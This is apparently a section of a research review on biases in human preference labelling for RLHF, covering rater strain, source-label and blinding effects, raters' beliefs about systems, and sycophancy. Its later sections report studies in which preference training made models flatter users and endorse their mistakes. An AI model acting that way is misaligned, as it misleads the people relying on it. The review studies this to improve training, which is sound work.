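Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain makes raters more likely to favour replies with immediate acknowledgement, unconditional validation, language that mirrors the user's feelings, and a long delay before any practical advice. They call this style *survival level emotional authenticity*. Suppose a user writes that their partner has left them. One reply spends three paragraphs agreeing that this is devastating and that the user has every right to feel as they do. Another offers a sentence of sympathy and then suggests calling a friend. If the hypothesis is right, a strained rater is more likely than a rested one to choose the first reply.

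The paper presents no rater data. Its argument rests partly on the idea that people use feelings as information and partly on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. But attachment theory describes what distressed people want for themselves, and raters judge comfort meant for someone else. A rater worn out by other people's suffering might just as easily find a long, sympathetic response tiresome.

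They suggest two pathways by which strain could reach preference labels:

- **Carry-over between jobs.** A worker who labels violent material in the morning may compare chatbot replies in the afternoon. In that case, changes in a rater's choices should follow earlier assignments, perhaps after a delay.
- **Exposure within preference work.** Some of the prompts that preference raters read concern self-harm, abuse or a crisis. Their choices should then drift within a session as the share of such prompts rises.

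Companies rarely publish how many people do both content moderation and preference ranking, but the search data shows that annotators often switch between tasks. On Microsoft's platform, which hosts thousands of kinds of task, only 28% of judges worked on a single kind in a day, and more than half did more than one kind within any twelve minutes. Mood could therefore plausibly carry over from one job to the other on any platform that offers both, though this doesn't show that it changes anyone's choices.

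Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and contrast most of them with what they would expect if training had simply made models warmer in general:

| Prediction under the strain hypothesis | Expected from general warmth | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their total exposure to disturbing content grows | Preferences stay stable over time | No, because it requires companies' records of individual raters |
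| Models show the style most in replies about trauma and loneliness, and least on factual questions | Models are equally warm on every topic | Yes, using public models |
| Models trained with different raters and conditions differ most on emotional prompts | None stated | Only if companies disclose those differences |
| On prompts about distress, affected models validate far more than they redirect | Validation and redirection are balanced | Only if companies disclose labelling conditions |
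| On borderline prompts, such as mentions of suicide, affected models offer support more often than stock refusals | Refusals are more common and more formulaic | Only if companies disclose labelling conditions |

Outsiders can now test the prediction that a model's warmth varies by topic, but confirming it would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis. A sensible developer would want a model to be gentler with a grieving user than with someone asking for the boiling point of water, and rested raters would probably want the same.

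Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study on three successive training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model. They would give each version 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, factual matters and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early the first validating sentence comes. The pilot could show that the measurements work, and perhaps that one model can pass an emotional style to another. It could not show anything about human strain, because OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of the measurements, not of the cause.

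Emotional differences between models may have causes other than rater strain. A company may have made its model emotionally engaging on purpose. A voice feature may make a model seem warmer regardless of its preference labels, and users may imagine warmth that isn't there. Hidden instructions or later rounds of training may also change a model's tone. Any of these could operate alongside rater strain, so it is impossible to tell from a model's replies alone how much strain contributed.

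Only the prediction about exposure concerns the raters' choices directly. A company could test it with its own logs, but it would have to account for changes in the prompts, the models and the instructions. If choices then proved stable over time, the hypothesis would be weaker. A drift would support it but wouldn't prove that strain was the cause, since raters also learn and get bored. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest controlled experiments that compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the material could traumatise people again.

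## Experiments on what raters expect from the source of a response

An experimenter can create an expectation by changing a one-line label above a text. For example, two groups can read the same advice about back pain, labeled as a doctor's for one group and a chatbot's for the other. If the experimenter assigned people to the groups at random and their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference. Mood experiments rarely isolate a cause this clearly, because a film meant to sadden viewers may bore some of them instead.

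Experiments are more informative when they vary the true author as well as the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that studies of AI labels usually use only human-made material, so they can measure the effect of the label but not of the actual source. Researchers who use both human and AI texts, and label some correctly and others wrongly, can separate raters' preference for the text itself from the effect of its label.

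### How an expectation could change a judgment

Seeing the name of a well-regarded model above a reply could make a rater enjoy the reply more. It could also change how the rater interprets an ambiguous passage. For example, "the evidence is mixed" sounds careful from a trusted source and evasive from a distrusted one. Or the rater could react to the reply as they would have without the name, but score it higher because they think their employer wants that model to win. Psychologists call the hints that lead people to such guesses *demand characteristics*.

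Telling raters that the company has no favourite may reduce the bias if they are trying to please the company, but not if knowing the source really makes the reply seem better to them. Researchers can test this by revealing the source only after raters have finished reading. Any effect that remains can't come from the reading itself, although raters may still reinterpret what they remember.

Expectations, like moods, should affect ratings least when a reply leaves little to interpret. If a model adds 17 and 25 and gets 43, a good reputation won't raise its rating much.

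### Rats, schoolchildren and wine

The American psychologist Robert Rosenthal made expectancy effects famous. In an experiment he published with Kermit Fode in 1963, students trained rats to run a maze. Some students believed their rats came from a clever strain and others from a dull one, but Rosenthal and Fode had handed out ordinary rats at random. The supposedly clever rats did better. In 1968 Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported a similar result from a primary school, where they had told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. Those pupils gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, mainly in the youngest classes.

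Both kinds of study drew heavy criticism. Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver questioned the statistics in many of the experimenter studies, and Robert Thorndike argued that the test used in the school study was unsuitable for such young children. When Stephen Raudenbush pooled later classroom experiments in 1984, he found the effect mostly where teachers had barely met their pupils before hearing the prediction. This may be because expectations lose influence once people have their own information.

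An expectation can also change the thing being judged. Students who expected their rats to do well said they had handled them more gently, so the rats may really have run better. Similarly, a rater in a live chat might ask a supposedly brilliant model fuller questions and get better replies, though a rater's expectations can't change a finished text. The term "Rosenthal effect" now also covers cases where the expectation changes only the judgment. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* uses it for investigators who interpret a result as the response they expected, even when that response is absent.

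Plassmann and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, scanned people's brains while they tasted wines. The participants were sometimes given the same wine again at a new price, though they believed that all the wines were different. They found a wine more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and activity rose in a brain area that neuroscientists associate with pleasure. Baba Shiv, one of the researchers, told Stanford's news service that price changes the experience itself as well as people's inferences about quality.

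The scans make it harder to believe that the participants only wanted to please the experimenters, though the brain activity may partly reflect their opinion of the wine instead of its taste. In Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*, Antonio Rangel, another of the researchers, argues that price and quality usually go together, so it is natural for the brain to use price as evidence of quality. Similarly, a rater who can't check a date can reasonably trust the model with the better record. But a reward model has to learn what is good about the text, which doesn't contain that record.

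### Patients judged with and without knowledge of their treatment

Clinical trials provide more exact measurements. In a few trials, two sets of assessors judged whether the same patients had improved, but only one set knew who had received the new treatment.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, reviewed 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Each outcome had two possible values, such as whether or not a wound had healed, and most outcomes required some personal judgment. For each set of assessors, the team calculated an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors' odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' odds ratio (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatments looked better to assessors who knew which patients had received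 them.

Suppose that 20 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated ones really fail to recover. The odds of failure are 0.25 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 0.375. An average unblinded assessor would report an odds ratio of 0.24, equivalent to counting about 14 failures among the treated patients instead of 20.

The raw counts show both kinds of shift from the earlier algebra. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones among untreated patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. They were somewhat more generous to everyone, but only their additional generosity toward treated patients biased the comparison.

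Checking agreement between assessors would have done little to reveal the bias. The two sets of assessors gave the same verdict on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the difference. Agreement checks could also miss bias among raters who share an expectation.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, did a similar review of outcomes measured on scales, such as the severity of wrinkles. They pooled 16 trials and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by a *d* of 0.23 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). Multiplying *d* by 1.81, a standard conversion, gives a shift of 0.42 on the log-odds scale that reward models use, close to the 0.45 in the earlier review. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design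 Biases in Randomized Trials*, also cite a third review, of how long patients went before some event, with an average ratio of 0.73.

If a rater's opinion of one of two equally good responses shifted by 0.45, an even split between them would become 61% to 39%. That shift is nearly four times the 0.12 in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration of rater strain.

However, the blinded and unblinded assessors often differed in more than what they knew. In the trial with the largest gap, the doctor who had injected a wrinkle filler inspected the patients in person and found a *d* of 1.57 in its favour, while three blinded investigators looked at photographs and found 0.47. Some of that gap may come from the photographs, and some from the doctor's hopes for their own work, which someone rating responses wouldn't share. In the 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that such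 differences in procedure explained the result. They also found no significant link between the bias and how involved the assessors were in the trial, although 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

A much larger study found no average bias. For the MetaBLIND project, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, gathered 142 meta-analyses in which some trials had used blinding and others hadn't (*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, 2020). Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, those with unblinded assessors reported almost exactly the same benefits as the rest (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). The ratio was no lower for the most subjective outcomes.

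MetaBLIND compared separate trials, each with its own patients, so other differences between the trials could have hidden the bias. For example, trials that skip blinding may also admit a wider range of patients and supervise their treatment less. The real benefit in those trials would then be smaller, which could offset the assessors' exaggeration. Mistakes about which trials had used blinding would also have pushed the ratio towards 1. The trials with two sets of assessors avoid these problems, but they are rare and may not be typical, since 15 of the 21 in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure.

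The results also conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because their intervals overlap. An average ratio of 0.9 is compatible with both intervals, and would turn an even split between two responses into about 53% against 47%. Knowing the source seems to shift subjective judgments considerably in some settings, but 0.64 seems too strong an estimate for the typical trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and that from comparisons between trials as less certain.

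People who judge their own symptoms may be easier to influence than outside assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded groups. When patients in trials of complementary medicine reported their own results, lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. A user who rates a chatbot's advice on their own insomnia is in much the same position as these patients.

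### Swapping "human" and "AI" labels

Several teams have applied the same method to AI writing. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paired human texts with versions by ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose the more readable paragraph, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped. Each combination of task and labelling had 600 pairs, with three workers judging each pair.

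In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage and asked 556 people which of the two better matched the named style. Each person judged five pairs under one of the same three conditions.

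The last column of the table estimates how often raters would prefer a text labelled human to an equally good text labelled AI. The estimate is half the difference between the log odds of choosing the human-written text under correct labels and under swapped labels, converted to a percentage.

| Experiment | Chose human text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Advantage of the "human" label in an even match |
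|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 67% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 69% |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 66% |
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 57% |

The label favoured the same side in every task, but its effect was 0.67 to 0.81 score units in the first study and only 0.28 in the second. Matching a named style is more specific than choosing the better summary, so it may leave less room for interpretation. The workers in the first study may also have relied on the labels to save effort, because a persuasion task paid 60 cents for reading about 500 words. A screen that differs from an ordinary one only in the words "human" and "AI" also strongly hints at the experiment's purpose.

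Neither study shows whether people favour humans or dislike AI, since both labels were on the screen together. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline separated the two in 2023 by having people rate advertising and campaign texts with or without knowing their source. Ratings rose when people knew that a human expert had written a text but did not change when they knew that AI had been involved, so Zhang and Gosline called the result human favouritism. If they are right, much of the effect should disappear when AI wrote both responses. In the literary experiment, the human label named Queneau, and his fame may also have drawn people to the text labelled as his. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels and found the same pattern, but only with AI models as the judges.

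The AI judges were more biased than the human participants. Thirteen models chose the GPT-4 passages 29.8% of the time under correct labels and 64.1% under swapped ones, a difference of 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the humans. Haverals and Martin also found that evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other, which fits the idea that a label changes how a reader interprets a text. Haverals and Martin suggest that models may have learned the bias partly from human preference data. Developers who use AI judges to produce preference labels therefore also have reason to hide the source of each response from the judges.

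An AI label can make a text seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate to a national sample of 3,861 people but didn't change their support for the policy it discussed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages persuaded 1,601 people about equally well whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human expert, or unlabeled. The accuracy result is more relevant to preference data because raters judge the text itself.

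Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recounts that describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A rater comparing a response labelled as human with one labelled as AI is also seeing such a mixture.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, drawn from studies up to 2023. It covers reactions to AI in general, including medical and financial advice. The online record of the full results, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average *d* of −0.21, where negative values mean a reaction against AI. In studies from 2020 onwards, the average was only −0.12. The results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could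 plausibly lie between −1.20 and 0.78.

The effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both AI and human versions and −0.19 when different people did, so seeing the sources together may strengthen the bias. It was −0.16 when participants' answers had real consequences for them and −0.22 when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the effect came only from a wish to please the experimenter, it should have weakened more when participants had something at stake.

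### Hiding the names of models

Most preference data compares one AI response with another, so labeling responses with the model's name is more relevant than labeling them "human" or "AI". A good opportunity to test the effect of model names came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and many users protested that the old model had been better.

An anonymous programmer built a website where visitors compared replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o without seeing the models' names. After several votes, the site told them which model they had favoured. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* reported that a slight majority of users who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. One user quoted by First AI Movers had expected an even split but chose GPT-5 about 80% of the time.

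People with surprising results were probably more likely to post them, and the site never asked anyone to vote with the names showing. The programmer had also told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart. Someone who loved GPT-4o for its long, chatty messages saw none on the site, so a vote for GPT-5 doesn't show that this person had been attached only to a name.

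Surge AI, which supplies human feedback to AI developers, instead had its evaluators hold live conversations with both models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B" in a random order for each conversation. The evaluators assessed 13 aspects of each model's personality and then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. This method kept more of each model's usual manner but made the models easier for an experienced user to recognise.

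Hiding the names shows what people prefer without them, but not how much the names matter. Measuring that requires showing the same replies to different people under correct names, swapped names and no names. If the name mattered as much as the label did to the readers of Queneau, a reply that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen 57% of the time under the favoured name and 43% under the other. An experiment would need only about 200 independent preference labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

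### Guessing the source from style

Raters can guess whether a person or a machine wrote a response even when it has no label. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators in several languages tended to prefer human text when they could clearly identify it and machine text when they couldn't. One Russian annotator identified the machine-written news every time and preferred the human articles, while two less accurate colleagues preferred the machine-written ones. The paper attributes this to a bias towards writing by other people.

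Another possible explanation is that an annotator who reads closely enough to identify the machine-written article may also notice that it is repetitive or says little. The same flaw would then both reveal the source and justify the preference, with no bias involved.

People do not always reject text that they think a machine wrote. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. If both figures count individual judgments, annotators preferred the answer they had called less human-like more than half the time. The paper acknowledges that asking both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies, but the usual worry is that thinking about the source would turn people against the AI.

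Raters' guesses about the source of a response have to be accurate to favour a particular source. In the summary task run by Zhu and colleagues, workers without labels correctly identified the human text 57% of the time, and in the other two tasks they did no better than chance. Suppose a guess in the summary task influenced workers as strongly as a printed label, which is probably an overestimate because they would have been unsure. The human text would then win only 53% of comparisons that would otherwise be split evenly, since wrong guesses would cancel most of the benefit from right ones. If workers guessed right 95% of the time, it would win 67%.

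Preference raters may be better at guessing which model wrote a response, because they read the same few models' output for weeks. The programmer who removed the formatting from GPT-4o and GPT-5 responses evidently thought ordinary users could recognise the models by it.

Raters' guesses about which model wrote a reply can favour a style even when the guesses are wrong. Suppose that raters trust the newest model and assume that it wrote any reply with bullet points. They will then rate replies with bullet points higher, whichever model wrote them. If the guesses are right only half the time, neither model gains, but the reward model still learns to score bullet points higher.

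### When the source affects training data

A standard RLHF comparison shows raters two anonymous responses from the same model. Raters know that an AI wrote both, so general distrust of AI or enthusiasm for it affects both responses about equally and mostly cancels out. Their choice can still be biased if they guess from style that the responses came from different versions of the model.

Comparisons between named models lack this protection. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters choose the one with the better reputation 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.28. The reward model's input doesn't include the names, so it learns to attribute the gap to some difference in the texts, perhaps one model's shorter paragraphs. In the earlier training formula with λ at 0.1, an extra 0.28 in score multiplies the odds of the favoured style by about 16.

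People who give feedback in a product, such as a thumbs-up, also know what they are using. A model's reputation, like a shared mood, can bias the comparison between old and new models if the developer pools ratings from before and after a well-publicised launch. Users may have rated the new model's replies higher partly because they had read that it was better, and the reward model would learn to favour whatever had changed in the style of the replies.

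## What raters believe about the AI system and the subject matter

Even when raters don't know which model wrote a response, their beliefs about what AI systems can do or about the topic can determine how they label it.

### A car crash before the labelling

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of raters' beliefs about a system in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking a slower car. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Every participant then compared 15 pairs of clips, knowing that their answers were meant to improve the car.

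Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one was faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the faster clip showed the car overtaking a slow driver and getting most of the way across a bridge, while the more cautious clip showed it staying behind and ending near the start of the bridge. Nothing went wrong in either clip, so the earlier video mattered only if people were also thinking about what the car might do at other times.

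Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the researchers' checks, which required them to reject with extreme confidence both a crash and a car running a red light. The researchers then dropped eight at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving), so it isn't clear whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

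Dandekar and colleagues report the size of the difference as *Cliff's delta*, which is based on every possible pairing of a person from the crash group with a person from the good-driving group. Delta is the share of pairs in which the person from the crash group gave more cautious answers on average, minus the share in which that person gave less cautious ones. It was 0.31, so if there were no ties, the person who had seen the crash was more cautious in about 66% of pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.56.

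A delta of 0.31 can come from a difference of much less than 31 percentage points in the chance of choosing a cautious clip. Delta compares people's averages, which vary less than single answers, so a small shift in each answer can separate two groups clearly. Suppose everyone makes 15 simple choices, and everyone in a group has the same chance, near 50%, of picking the cautious clip. A difference of about seven points between the groups would then produce a delta of 0.31. If people within each group also differ in how cautious they are, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups would have to be about 13 points. The true figure may differ from both estimates, because participants answered on a graded scale and the analysis left out many of their answers.

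It left them out because it used only answers participants had marked as extremely confident. Dandekar and colleagues argue that unconfident answers on online recruitment sites often come from people who are rushing or have lost interest. But the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their choices. If the crash made people hesitate over fast clips, dropping the hesitant answers would make that group look more cautious even if its choices hadn't changed. The researchers also excluded 44% of participants after assigning them to groups, which weakens the guarantee that the groups were otherwise alike.

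The crash may also have frightened people, and fear affects judgments of risk. To check whether the videos changed opinions of the car, Dandekar and colleagues asked people which skills it still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the written answers for safety concerns. The crash group's answers were more negative. But the study didn't measure mood, so some of the effect on choices could have come from fear. The experiment is good evidence that what people see of a system beforehand can change their labels, but weak evidence about how much.

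Raters' beliefs about an AI system's ability may affect their ratings less for chatbots than for cars. A driving clip stops mid-journey, so the viewer has to imagine the rest, while a chatbot's reply is usually complete. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models treats each reply as a single step, which largely removes the differences between theories of how people judge a sequence of actions. Beliefs about ability should matter more when raters compare an AI agent's unfinished work, such as two ways to start reorganising a company's files.

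Raters who believe an AI system will learn from their answers could rate even a single reply differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because of this belief, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. For example, a rater who enjoys a sarcastic reply might mark it down because they think other users shouldn't get one.

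### How a wrong belief could damage training

Dandekar and colleagues also propose a formula for labels that depend on beliefs. An earlier theory held that raters judge each action in a clip on the assumption that the system will act perfectly afterwards. In the new *belief-based model*, raters instead imagine how this particular system would carry on:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (S1 − S2)))

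S1 and S2 are the scores of the two clips. Each score adds up how much better or worse every action in the clip is than leaving the choice to the imagined system, with later steps counting for less. The number α (alpha) measures how consistently the rater prefers the clip with the higher score. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores that depend on the rater's opinion of the system.

In their simplest example, a system can take a safe action worth nothing or a risky one, after which its next move either wins or loses. Say a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1. A rater who expects the system to win 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points, and prefers it. If the trained system wins only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.4 points, and the rater's label trains the system to take a bad gamble.

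They prove a limit on the harm from one such mistake. δ is the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's value and an ideal rater's estimate. The discount factor γ ("gamma") is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

lost performance ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

A wrong estimate can lead the system to choose the wrong action in one situation, which loses at most δ points each time. In the worst case, the system is in that situation at every step, and the discounted losses add up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the total loss is at most 20 points. A tighter limit accounts for how often the situation arises. If it makes up 5% of the system's time, weighted by the same discount, the limit falls to one point.

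The proof assumes that raters always follow their beliefs, that training makes the system follow every label, and that the system stores a separate choice for each situation. It also assumes that the ideal rater's estimates equal the trained system's true values. A language model doesn't store separate choices, so a mistaken label about one situation can change its behaviour in others, and the limit doesn't account for this effect.

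To study imperfect systems, Dandekar and colleagues simulated one crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. The system could move at random some of the time, and the simulated raters had a belief about how often it did. When it never moved at random, the trained system scored 7.92 on average if the raters knew this, and 1.71 if they wrongly thought it moved at random 30% of the time.

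Too much confidence in the system could also do harm. Raters who assumed a clumsy system had perfect control taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of clumsiness. The exception was when the system moved at random 10% of the time, where raters who thought it was perfect got a score of 3.11, against 1.47 for raters with accurate beliefs. The simulated raters followed the belief-based model by design, so the results show what would happen if people labelled this way, not whether they do.

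### When a belief should affect the label

The simulation implies that a developer shouldn't try to remove all influence of raters' beliefs about the system. According to Dandekar and colleagues, ideal raters would label while keeping in mind the best system that training could produce, which may be far from perfect.

The same reasoning can apply to a chatbot. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child. One reply calculates the dose correctly, and the other directs the parent to the table on the packet. The first may be better here. But if the model gets one such calculation in 20 wrong, a rater who knows this has good reason to prefer the second, because the rater's choice will also affect how the model answers other parents.

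A rater who believes a model is unreliable at calculations may prefer responses that avoid them. This biases the labels if the belief is false, and a belief that is true now may become false later. If a developer reuses the labels to train a more accurate model, that model would learn to avoid calculations it could do reliably. The reward model can't correct for this because its training data doesn't include the rater's belief.

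A difference between two groups' labels therefore doesn't, on its own, show which group was wrong. In the driving experiment, the two videos gave opposite impressions of the same car, so at least one group had a misleading picture of it. Briefing raters accurately about a system's limits would address false beliefs without asking them to ignore true ones.

### Preference for agreement with the user

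Researchers have studied raters' beliefs about the subject matter mainly through sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 record how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice, holding the others constant.

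Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, equivalent to a score gap of 0.24 between two otherwise equal responses. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices held out from the analysis, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

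A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from mistaken ones. They used a language model to grade responses in Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (a website where members of the public vote between responses from different models) and Community Alignment (a dataset with raters from five countries). The grading model placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. In a separate check, its judgments matched those of the majority of three human judges on 92% of examples.

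The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
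| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In Anthropic's data the preference was strong for valid factual claims and weak for invalid moral ones, which suggests that much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found was reasonable. The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying, because voters there favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't hold other features constant, so some of these differences may come from length, tone or writing quality.

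Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment raters may think more about values. As the stakes of the question rose, the preference for agreement increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. A finding from one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

### Whose belief the label reflects

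These analyses measured agreement with the user, not with the rater. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater might choose a reply that endorses a user's mistake. The rater may know that the user is wrong but find the reply more supportive, or may share the mistaken belief and think the reply is correct.

If the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Suppose that people who hold a misconception choose the reply that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the users who state the misconception label the replies themselves, they choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time. If independent raters label the replies and a fifth of those raters hold the misconception, they choose it only 38% of the time, so most labels favor the other reply.

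Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. The large Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits it, since voters there usually judge replies to their own prompts. Anthropic's raters also wrote their own messages, but their figure for the same kind of claim was small. These paid raters may have asked about things they didn't believe, so the comparison doesn't show whether the conjecture is right.

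Sharma and colleagues tested independent raters using prompts about 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they paired a reply that explained the mistake with a persuasive reply that endorsed it. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise, as measured by the probability Claude 2 assigned to its being true.

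The persuasive replies were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Nobody asked the workers beforehand what they believed, so those who chose the false reply may have already held the misconception or may have learned it from the reply. Prior belief explains the label only in the first case.

### How training can strengthen a preference for agreement

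Training can magnify any difference in scores, including a slight preference for agreement. To predict when it will magnify this preference, Shapira and colleagues take the pairs in which one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each pair, they calculate the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the endorsement, then average the results. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, an average above zero means that light training will make the language model endorse mistakes more often.

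The average log-odds can be below zero even if endorsements win most of the labels. For example, an endorsement might win 60% of the labels against each of nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. It wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so light training would slightly reduce endorsement.

The condition can also hold when raters favour neither side of a debate. If they prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to favour pro-nuclear answers for supporters of nuclear power and anti-nuclear answers for opponents. Balancing the dataset between the two sides would not solve this problem.

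Experiments with trained models give mixed evidence on whether training on human preferences increases sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be the only cause.

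Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using AI judges instead of human labels. They told some judges to reward values such as supportiveness and others to reward the opposite. After ten training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to show the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, so the result shows that training can amplify such a preference but not how often this happens by accident.

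### Annotators' attitudes

None of these studies recorded what raters themselves believed. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did so for a related task, labelling offensive posts. They asked 641 American crowd workers to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answer questions about their own attitudes.

Raters' attitudes strongly predicted how they rated anti-Black posts. The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the posts (r = −0.574, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This scale accounted for about a third of the variation in average ratings. Raters who thought hate speech was more harmful found the posts more racist (r = 0.528).

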